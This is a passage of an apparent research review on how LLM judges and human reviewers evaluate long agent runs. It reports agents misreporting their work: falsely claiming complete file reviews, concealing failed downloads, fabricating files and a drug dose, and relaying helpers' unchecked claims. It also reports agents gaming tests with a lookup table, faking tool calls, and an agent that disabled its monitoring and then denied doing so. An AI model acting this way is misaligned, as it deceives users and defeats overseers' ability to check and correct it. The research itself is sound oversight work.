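| Reply only | Judge the reply | 0 | 0.14 | 23% |
| Reply only | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.18 | 16% |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0% |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0% |

No instruction made up for the missing steps. The −0.01 comes from one pair of identical prompts that got different verdicts because of slight randomness in the software. When the judge could see the steps, the instructions affected what it caught. When asked only about the reply, it still caught every skipped check and wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools. No combination handled invented promises well. A separate check of the reply against the record might do better, but Mohammadi did not test one.

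Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. When the same 14-billion-parameter model acted as the agent in 60 runs, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped early. The step judge caught only 6, though it had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the 7 it missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order and replied as if it had resolved the case. The outcome-only judge caught 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, while the step judge flagged 4 of those. Some of these flags may have been correct, because the checker can't detect wrong tools or invented promises.

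How much a judge needs to see also depends on what it is asked to judge. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tested five frontier models on the kind of reduced logs that monitoring software keeps. The models detected almost perfectly whether a run had failed, but they identified the step where the failure began at most 0.5% of the time. A reduced log could therefore support a reward for the whole run but not feedback on the step that caused the failure.

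### Judges that credit a confident account

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), five judge models read transcripts of simulated customer-service agents. Some agents had told customers that a task, such as a refund, was done when the database showed that it was not. The test measured how often a judge gave one of these false successes a higher likelihood of failure than it gave a real success. Guessing would score 50%, and no judge scored above 65% with any of several kinds of prompt. For four of the five judges, hiding the agent's closing message slightly improved the best score compared with asking the same basic question about the full transcript.

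When two agents had both failed, judges also rated the one that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than the one that falsely claimed success 70–82% of the time. Rewards based on these scores would tend to favour false claims of success over admissions of failure, though the test compared different runs rather than two reports of the same run.

Advani concludes that the judges had the information but failed to use it. Giving them the full task specification hardly helped, and a simple classifier based on the words in the transcript scored about 83% on new tasks. The classifier's score shows that the transcripts contained clues to the outcome. But the classifier, unlike the judges, had learned from labelled examples which words accompany failure in these settings, and it scored below 70% when moved between airline and retail tasks. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet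 4.5, are also older than today's strongest models.

Passing a failed run because the agent describes it well is known as *over-crediting*. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce it in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* by repeatedly revising a judge's written criteria against runs with known outcomes. Of 52 failed customer-service runs, a judge with generic criteria passed 9 and a judge with the revised criteria passed 6. In one of the three runs that only the first judge passed, both judges could see that a booking tool had returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent reported a successful booking.

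Three runs are too few to show a reliable improvement. Both judges also rejected 8 of the 10 successful runs. The generic judge passed 20% of successful runs and 17% of failed ones, so it could barely distinguish them. A low rate of over-crediting, like high recall, can simply reflect a judge's tendency to reject. The judge was the same seven-billion-parameter model that had acted as the agent.

### Access to evidence and use of it

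Stronger judges with their own tools can also fail to act on what they find. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges an agent's full trajectory and let them run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers then added a note falsely stating that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note reversed up to 40% of previously correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, then failed the run because the note said it was incomplete.

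In 67–75% of these harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. A one-line warning not to defer cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced how often a note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%.

Extra material can lead judges to overlook evidence they would otherwise use, even when nobody fabricated the material. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), judges had to spot answers that cited replaced internet standards. They could read the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new standard. GPT-5.5 caught 23 of 24 outdated citations from these texts alone, but only 9 when it also received an incomplete record that listed the old standards as still in force. The number Gemini 3.1 Pro caught fell from 23 to 1.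 When the record was presented as an unverified note, three of the four judges regained most of the catches they had lost, but false alarms also returned.

An agent's account of its own work can also lead a judge to reject correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five judges reviewed restaurant recommendations with increasingly detailed descriptions of how an assistant had supposedly checked them. The judges could always see customer reviews that exposed any error, and they caught at least 99% of errors at every level of detail. But when the reviews did not name the restaurant, the share of correct recommendations that the judges rejected rose from 39% with no description of the checks to 60% with the most detailed one. Three open-weight models accounted for most of the increase, while the rates for the two Claude Opus models changed little.

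Chen and colleagues distinguish a judge's *sensitivity*, its ability to tell good work from bad, from its *criterion*, the amount of doubt it needs before it rejects work. The descriptions mainly changed the criterion. Paired discrimination, the gap between the rejection rates for flawed and correct work, does not separate the two. It shrank from about 60 to 40 points here, although sensitivity had not fallen. The descriptions were also only claims about checking, unlike the tool results in Mohammadi's test, which were evidence of what had happened.

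As with human evaluators, the right remedy depends on whether a judge lacks evidence or fails to use it.

### Judging single actions as more of a run appears

The value of an action may become clear only later. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked a model called JEV whether individual actions had helped complete household tasks in a text-based simulation. In one task, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. It put the cold mug away, took it out again, heated it and then put it back.

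| What JEV could see | Score for putting the cold mug away | Score for opening the microwave |
|---|---|---|
| The run up to the action | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| The action's immediate result as well | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| A quarter of the remaining run as well | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| The whole run | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The immediate result made the judgment worse because the mug was now in the cabinet, as the task seemed to require. Only later steps showed that opening the microwave had been useful. Across 167 runs, an action's rank within its run moved by an average of 1.95 places once JEV received the immediate result, and by 3.30 places once it received everything. These figures don't measure how much the judgments improved.

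JEV's scores also depended on the question it was asked. With the whole run visible and asked whether each action had helped, it scored actions that achieved part of the task 0.36 higher than actions that did nothing. The difference was only 0.05 when it was asked whether the task would succeed.

Liu and colleagues then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using both the scores and a reward for completing the task. The model completed 82.9% of the household tasks when JEV was shown the whole run and judged whether each action helped, compared with 72.8% in earlier published results for training on task completion alone. When JEV was shown the whole run but predicted success instead, the model completed 69.3%, less than the 78–79% it completed when JEV was shown only the run up to each action.

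Of these studies, only this one trained an agent on its judge's scores. It was not a strong test of whether an agent would learn to exploit the judge, because the agent was also rewarded for real success and no run lasted more than 30 actions. The other studies tested judges on runs by agents that had not been trained on the judges' scores. A judge that does well on such runs may do worse once agents are trained on its scores, as the fixed monitors of Li and colleagues did when agents learned to evade them.

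## What deployed agents report about their own work

Users of released agents are often in the same position as an outcome-only judge, because they read the final reply and seldom check the steps behind it. Researchers have compared agents' reports with records of what the agents did and found frequent false reports when tasks were tedious or impossible, though the causes are much less certain.

### Reviews that skip files

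*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called OverclaimBench. An agent *overclaims* when it reports work that its own record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This definition does not depend on the agent's intentions or the quality of the finished work.

In each of the five tasks, the agent reviews a large folder of files and writes a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in the files to see what a careless review would miss.

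| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review cloud infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm's automatic response is switched off |
| Decide whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for the first account only |
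| Check mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Plan two weeks of a software team's work | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

The prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews and did not encourage them to cut corners. Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line software, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs.

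To measure coverage, a program counted a file as read if at least one line of text found only in that file appeared in the output of the agent's tools or those of any helper agents it had started. If a run left files unread, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's reply and saved report with a list of the files the agent had and had not opened. The judge decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, did not mention it or falsely claimed a complete review.

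Agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). They falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs, did not mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call both the false claims and the omissions "misleading". Together, these misleading reports occurred in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or 54.6% of all runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | False claims | Omissions | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
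|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 35 | 5 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 42 | 5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48 | 14 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 42 | 15 | 85% |
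| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 28 | 46 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 96% |

Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221 files of the payments service and added that this was "not a sample". It had not opened 46 of them, and one of those contained the only planted defect it missed.

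### Missed defects

When agents falsely claimed to have reviewed everything, they missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% when they opened every file. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others, so unread files, rather than the false claim, probably caused the misses.

Agents that admitted gaps missed even more defects, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where defects were harder to find. But a reader who sees an admission knows that more checking is needed. A reader who believes an agent read every file will take its silence about a defect as a sign that there isn't one, much as a trusting evaluator in the CUDA example takes a log with no errors as a sign that none occurred.

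### Objections to the measure

Searching for known security problems can be a sensible way to review a large folder without opening every file. OverclaimBench partly allows for this. It counts a file as read if a single line of it appears in a search result, and an agent can disclose that it searched. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said it had read about 100 of the 221 files in full and searched the rest for particular problems, and the judge classed this as an admission.

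The objection applies more strongly to omissions. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not mention that 85 remained unread. A reader who expected a partial review might not be misled. Counting only false claims lowers the overall rate from 80.4% to 52.8% of incomplete runs and changes the ranking. Grok-4.6 falls from 76% to 10%, the lowest rate of any model. Claude Fable 5 barely changes, at 74%, and so moves from fourth-lowest to second-highest.

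The measure also treats an agent that skipped one file the same as one that skipped hundreds. Smyth and colleagues reply that agents which had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as those which had read nearly all of it. OverclaimBench also would not count a claim to have read everything as false if the agent had opened every file, but in 17.8% of such runs the agent read less than half of the text.

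Another possible weakness is the judge, which comes from the same company as three of the tested models. When Smyth and colleagues had it assess each incomplete run eight times, its verdicts were unanimous for 91% of the runs, and the misleading rate barely changed. This shows the judge is consistent but not that it is accurate. Most of the inconsistencies were about whether a report made a false claim or only omitted the gap, which doesn't affect the 80.4%.

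The choice of tasks is harder to defend. The researchers used large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler versions did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. They accept that the rates describe demanding reviews, not agents' work in general. OverclaimBench therefore shows that overclaiming is common under some realistic conditions, but not how often an ordinary user will encounter it.

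### Obstacles that agents conceal

OverclaimBench's tasks are long but possible. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead studied what agents report when an obstacle prevents them from doing what the user asked. It tested 11 models on 200 tasks, each with one of five obstacles.

| Obstacle | What the agent concealed | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
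| The tool for opening the file was broken | That it could not read the file | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | That the file was insufficient | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but one with a similar name was not | That it had used the other file | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| The agent had no download tool | That the download had failed | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | That the download had failed | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

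When the file did not exist, agents wrote a fake copy and presented it as real in an average of 45% of attempts. Guo and colleagues did not count a fake if the agent gave any hint that the contents were synthetic. Some records show that the agent had noticed the problem. One agent's search for a drug dose ended with "Dose found: None", but the agent reported a specific dose anyway.

Guo and colleagues count a run as deceptive when the report looks like a success but the full record shows a failure. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the user believes the report, such a run has an overestimation error of 1.

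Some of the concealment depended on how users phrased their requests. Many tasks with a broken tool or an unhelpful file required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which may leave no room to report a failure. Dropping this requirement reduced concealment in all three models the researchers retested, for example from 87.5% to 47.5% in a version of DeepSeek-V3.1. Telling agents not to guess and to report any problems reduced concealment from 64–83% to 25–50%.

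These models are older than the ones in OverclaimBench, and GPT-5 served as the judge as well as being one of the models tested.

### False reports that developers noticed

Deliberately obstructed tasks can't show how often the problem arises in ordinary work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for it in 20,574 real coding sessions that developers had made public. A language model searched the sessions for episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or intended, and the developer objected. A second pass discarded poorly supported cases, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

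Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of these episodes. Typically, the agent said that a feature worked or a test had passed, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. In more than a quarter of these cases, the agent had also broken one of the developer's explicit requirements, sometimes while reporting that it had met it.

The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not of sessions or agents' reports. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so even if each came from a different session, developers caught a false report in at most 18% of sessions. The true rate of false reports could be higher, because the method misses those that developers didn't notice or that they corrected without comment. Training that relies on users' ratings also misses false reports that users don't notice.

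The share of episodes with inaccurate self-reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so inaccurate reports may not have become more frequent. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 50 and those with inaccurate reports fell from 20 to 15, the share would rise from 20% to 30%. When Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. Part of the overall increase may be due to the growing proportion of command-line sessions, where a larger share of episodes had inaccurate reports (26.7%, against 20.4% in code-editor sessions).

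The logs also reveal little about causes. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of about 48% of the inaccurate self-reports.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers can examine a model's private reasoning and training, which outside researchers usually can't. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, acknowledges that the earlier model o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken or tasks it had completed. It says a model may learn such deception from deceptive text in its original training data, or may learn during reinforcement learning to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

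Smyth and colleagues cite the card as attributing o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, but the card doesn't establish which source was responsible for o3's behaviour.

To reduce deception in GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. The table compares how often the two reasoning models gave deceptive responses.

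| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

In conversations representative of real use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. The flags covered several kinds of deception, some of them minor, and about a fifth of them were probably wrong.

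The improvement did not extend to every kind of obstacle. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 always disclosed that the file it was asked to download did not exist, but when the download tool was missing, it concealed this in 72.5% of attempts. The later GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped part of a task it could have completed.

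More recent system cards still track these behaviours. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking repeats the tests from the GPT-5 card and adds one for using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. According to Smyth and colleagues, the cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and the GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

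Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when instructed to. The company's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had made a false report about monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent was moving a program to a new setup and removed its monitoring to match a reference version. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Astra.

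The agent had considered whether to preserve the monitoring and took a routine instruction as permission to remove it. That does not explain the false denial. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation and had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring.

Research on overclaiming compares an agent's report with a record of its work, which works only if the agent can't alter the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

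### Possible causes of overclaiming

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to have finished their work. A grader who sees only a summary may prefer a report that claims a complete review to one that admits skipping half the files. On a long task, claiming to have read every file also takes much less effort than reading them.

Other evidence suggests that models pay attention to how graders will score them. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that in 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 followed the grader's supposed preferences more than earlier ones did. Controlled experiments have shown that an unchecked reward can teach a model to bluff.

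None of this shows what the graders of the released agents saw. They may have seen only final replies, or had the full record and failed to use it, as some automated judges do. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training pressure caused the overclaiming they measured.

Even a grader who saw and understood everything might not have prevented the false reports. If the training tasks were short enough that models always did the work they reported, nothing in training would have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only on larger tasks. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but departs from the intended goal elsewhere. Preventing it would then require longer training tasks, on which some reports turn out to be false, as well as a better view for the grader.

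Agents might also keep poor track of their own work. An agent might list 240 filenames and later write as if it had read the files, or it might pass on a helper agent's claim without checking it. Smyth and colleagues found a related error when they gave a model a single faulty proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected instead of the one it was given.

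If agents track their work poorly, they should also sometimes report gaps in reviews that were complete. OverclaimBench can't show whether this happened, because it classified complete runs automatically, without examining what the agents claimed. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that poor tracking is not the whole problem. Agents disclosed failures much more often when told to report them, even though the instruction gave them no new information about what had gone wrong. The instruction may also have made them check more carefully.

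Models may also have learned the habit from text before any reinforcement learning. People usually write review reports after finishing the review, so a model that imitates such reports may claim to have read everything because the reports tend to say so. This could happen without a fallible grader or any attempt to mislead.

The success of OpenAI's training against deception doesn't show where the false claims came from, because rewarding admissions could reduce them whatever their origin. OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. The reason for this improvement is equally unclear, because the company had changed both the original training data and the grading used in reinforcement learning.

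A more informative experiment would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with a grader that sees only the final reply for some copies and the full record for others. If training on appearances causes overclaiming, the copies graded on replies alone should overclaim more. Each condition would need many runs, because Feng and colleagues found that disclosure rates vary widely between runs of the same training procedure. Testing the model before reinforcement learning would show whether it already overclaimed.

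Researchers could test whether agents make false claims because they lose track of their work. After the agents finish a task but just before they write their reports, researchers could give some of them an automatically generated list of the files they opened and give the others only a reminder to be accurate. If the list reduced false claims much more than the reminder did, the agents had probably lost track of their work. If neither helped, that explanation would be less likely.

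Testing for goal misgeneralisation would require the training records, which developers hold. These could show whether, during training, the agent ever reported work it had not done, and whether the grader rewarded those reports.

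## How the failures change with longer and more autonomous tasks

Longer tasks usually contain more steps that the evaluator doesn't see. Lang and colleagues' theorem applies to a task of any fixed length, but it doesn't show how fast deceptive inflation or overjustification grows as tasks get longer.

An upper limit on the damage does follow from the inequality that Li and colleagues proved, in which the true return lost in training can't exceed the shift in the evaluator's average error. Suppose that each attempt has h hidden steps, that each hidden step is worth between r_min and r_max, and that later rewards are not discounted. An evaluator who values the visible steps correctly can then misjudge an attempt by at most h(r_max − r_min) in either direction. The error can swing from one extreme to the other, so

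J(π*) − J(π_obs) ≤ 2h(r_max − r_min).

If each step is worth between 0 and 1, the limit is 20 for 10 hidden steps and 2,000 for 1,000. Discounting caps the limit, at 200 when γ is 0.99, however many steps are hidden.

The actual loss can be lower than the upper limit. Suppose an agent spends 1,000 unseen steps building a program that works only if every step is right, and the user then runs it. Skipping a step would earn the agent nothing because the program would fail, so the loss could be zero. Hidden steps also matter only if they can affect the value of the work. An hour of waiting for a download lengthens a run but gives the evaluator nothing more to misjudge.

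### A reviewer who checks a fixed number of steps

A simple model shows how longer runs could weaken oversight. In it, an evaluator checks k of a run's T steps, chosen at random, and recognises any fault in them. The main theorem does not cover such random checks.

If the run contains one fault, the evaluator finds it with probability k/T. If the agent gains g from the fault, the penalty for being caught must exceed gT/k to deter it. The table assumes 20 checks and a gain of 1 per fault.

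| | 50 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a single fault | 40% | 2% |
| Penalty needed to deter it | 2.5 | 50 |
| Expected faults, if each step has a 2% chance of one | 1 | 20 |
| Chance of finding at least one of these | 33% | 33% |
| Expected faults left unfound | 0.6 | 19.6 |

When faults are equally frequent in short and long runs, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, at either length. A manager who tracked only how often reviews found a problem would notice no change, even though the share of faults found had dropped from 40% to 2%. Deterrence would also weaken, because an agent with this fault rate gains 20 times as much from the longer run but is no more likely to be caught. To deter it, the penalty has to rise from about 3 to about 60.

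### How well judges find mistakes in long runs

Real evaluators may also fail to recognise a fault when they see it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied where 2,518 agent runs went wrong. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, defined as the earliest decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that led away from any solution. The researchers turned 1,423 of the runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and asked six models to find the first mistake.

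The last column of the table shows how well the best judge could tell whether a run had failed at all. Each figure is the share of failed runs that the judge flagged minus the share of correct runs that it flagged, and follows from the precision and recall that Rahman and colleagues report.

| Domain | Average steps per run | Found the exact first mistake (best judge) | Gap between failed and correct runs flagged (best judge) |
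|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 28 | 26.8% | 28 points |
| Computer use | 33 | 32.3% | 41 points |
| Science | 10 | 63.2% | 68 points |

Judges often came close. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of failed runs and came within three steps in 48.7%.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that longer runs make mistakes harder to locate but do not make failures harder to detect. They base the second claim on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, which reached 88% in computer use and 80% in science. But 75% of the computer-use runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored 86%. In science, where 37% had failed, the same judge would have scored only 54%. Flagging every run would not increase the gaps in the table, which suggest that detection was also easiest on the short science runs.

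The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the three domains differ in many other ways and the science set has only 38 failed runs. A random guess at the step is also more likely to be right in a short run. The paper states that judges also made their largest errors on the longest runs within each domain, but it gives no figures.

Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Clustering makes a run with many mistakes easier to spot than the 2% fault rate in the sampling model suggests. If 100 of 1,000 steps are faulty, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. However, the reviewer may find a consequence of the original mistake and then have to trace it back. Checking only the last step would seldom help, because it looked correct in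 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested a judgment closer to the comparisons used in RLHF. Their evaluators chose the better of two complete runs in each of 1,171 pairs, so guessing would be right half the time. General language models read both runs together. Most of the specialised reward models were scalar models, which scored each run separately.

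| Turns in the run | Language-model judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Accuracy rose and then fell as runs got longer. The language models did better on the longest runs than on the shortest, while the scalar models fell close to chance. Task type may explain part of this pattern, because many of the shortest runs came from tasks where no available tool could help, and those were hard for the judges.

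The language models look worse when the pairs are sorted by amount of text. Their accuracy fell sharply for pairs above 32,000 tokens, and several did worse than chance. But this drop probably comes from few examples, because the longest single run in the benchmark had fewer than 30,000 tokens and only pairs of unusually long runs could total more than 32,000.

Some of the errors could affect what an agent learns on long tasks. Judges often failed to penalise a safety violation that followed many harmless turns. When a task needed no tools, they often preferred agents that used tools anyway over agents that answered directly. Training on that preference would reward a form of overjustification.

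### Length and difficulty

Longer tasks are often harder, and their tests may cover less of the work. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests used the same features in combination, so the difference between the two pass rates shows how much the visible tests overrated a program.

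The largest differences grew with program size. At the 90th percentile, the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

The number of visible tests barely changed, averaging 53 for programs under 10,000 lines and 54 for those over 25,000. The agents therefore had about ten tests per thousand lines on the shorter tasks and about one on the longer ones. This resembles the evaluator who makes 20 checks regardless of the run's length, except that the agents knew which checks to expect.

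Most of the gap between visible and hidden test scores did not come from deliberate cheating. Agents commonly wrote parts that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on a compiler task. Some agents evidently lacked the ability to build the larger program, which better feedback alone could not fix.

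In the compiler task, the search program also selected an attempt that only appeared better. One agent stored the expected results of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, and its "compiler" looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program kept the lookup table because of its higher visible score. Nobody retrained the agent, so choosing among finished attempts was enough to cause this failure.

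According to Smyth and colleagues, METR found in 2026 that agents cheated more on its hardest tasks. This can happen even if oversight stays the same, because an agent has more to gain from cheating when an honest attempt is likely to fail. Longer tasks can make honest attempts more likely to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its errors, it completes 50 steps correctly 61% of the time but 200 steps only 13% of the time. Under the rule that Bottman and Oblomkov tested, a bluff that earns half the reward for success would be worse than an honest attempt at the 50-step task but better than one at the 200-step task.

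METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) draws its incidents from system cards, private reports by companies and METR's own tests. It covers how far an agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it did to avoid detection. Such a collection documents serious behaviour but can't show how the frequency of that behaviour changes with task length alone.

A run may also be long because it is going badly. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, since repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) report on 20 technical tasks that they estimate would take experts 40 to 400 hours each. On one task, failed runs used a median of 9.0 million tokens, compared with 2.2 million for successful runs. On another, the figures were nearly equal, at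 19.5 and 18.5 million. Comparing long and short runs of the same task therefore does not isolate the effect of length either.

### Delegation and supervision

Agents with more autonomy may also hand work to other agents. Smyth and colleagues studied this in a further 1,200 runs of their file-review tasks. They required six models to use helper agents in half of the runs and prohibited helpers in the other half. The files and task prompts were otherwise identical. Each model did each task 20 times under each condition.

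Agents opened every file more often when they delegated, although the improvement was unclear for GPT-5.6-terra. But when agents delegated and still left files unread, they hid this in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model. This share was higher with delegation than without it for the three Claude models, and at or near 100% in both conditions for the three GPT models. Agents falsely claimed a complete review less often overall with delegation, but they still did so in half of the delegated reviews that remained incomplete.

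The higher share among the Claude models does not show that delegation made them less honest. With delegation, the models completed some reviews that would otherwise have had gaps, so the incomplete reviews in the two conditions may differ. The number of misleading reports can also fall while the share rises. In a hypothetical example, if incomplete reviews fell from 60 to 40 in every 100 and the misleading share of them rose from 75% to 90%, the number of misleading reports would fall from 45 to 36.

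Delegation can also give the main agent a partial view, if it sees its helpers' reports but not their work. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 sometimes relays helpers' claims without verifying them. Even if each of ten helpers reports accurately 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten reports are accurate.

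The delegation experiment deliberately changed one condition while holding the task fixed, whereas several things changed at once in the other comparisons.

| Comparison | What else differed |
|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: long and short domains | Type of work and the feedback available to the agent |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues: runs with many and few turns | Type of task |
| Zhao and colleagues: large and small programs | Difficulty and the number of tests per line |
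| Smyth and colleagues: with and without helpers | Nothing in the task, but a different set of reviews remained incomplete |

None of these studies compared the same agents on the same tasks with and without a human supervisor. The closest evidence concerns automatic feedback. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed, software-engineering agents usually overlooked their first mistake but still solved the task 72% of the time, while computer-use agents usually noticed theirs but solved the task only 19% of the time. Average run length was similar for both. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to failing tests and error messages, which let a programming agent see that something is wrong and confirm a repair, though they call the comparison preliminary.

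An experiment could separate the effects of task length, helpers and supervision by asking agents to review 10, 100 or 1,000 files of equal size and difficulty. Researchers would test each length with and without helpers, and with and without a supervisor who inspects the work along the way. If false reports became more common with length in every condition, length would be a more likely cause.

### The cost of human review

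An evaluator who checks 20 randomly chosen steps of a 50-step run has a 40% chance of finding a single faulty step. Keeping that chance in a 1,000-step run requires 400 checks. If each check takes two minutes, the review grows from 40 minutes to more than 13 hours.

A reviewer would have much less to read than a run's total token count. The runs of Desai and colleagues averaged 27.2 million tokens, but most of this was earlier text that the software sent back to the model at every step. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the total, or about 150,000 tokens per run. Reading that much ordinary prose at 250 words a minute would take more than seven hours, not counting the results of the agent's commands. Wang and colleagues excluded seven logs longer than 200,000 characters from their study of failed runs because, they reasoned, neither a person nor a model reads such a log in one pass.

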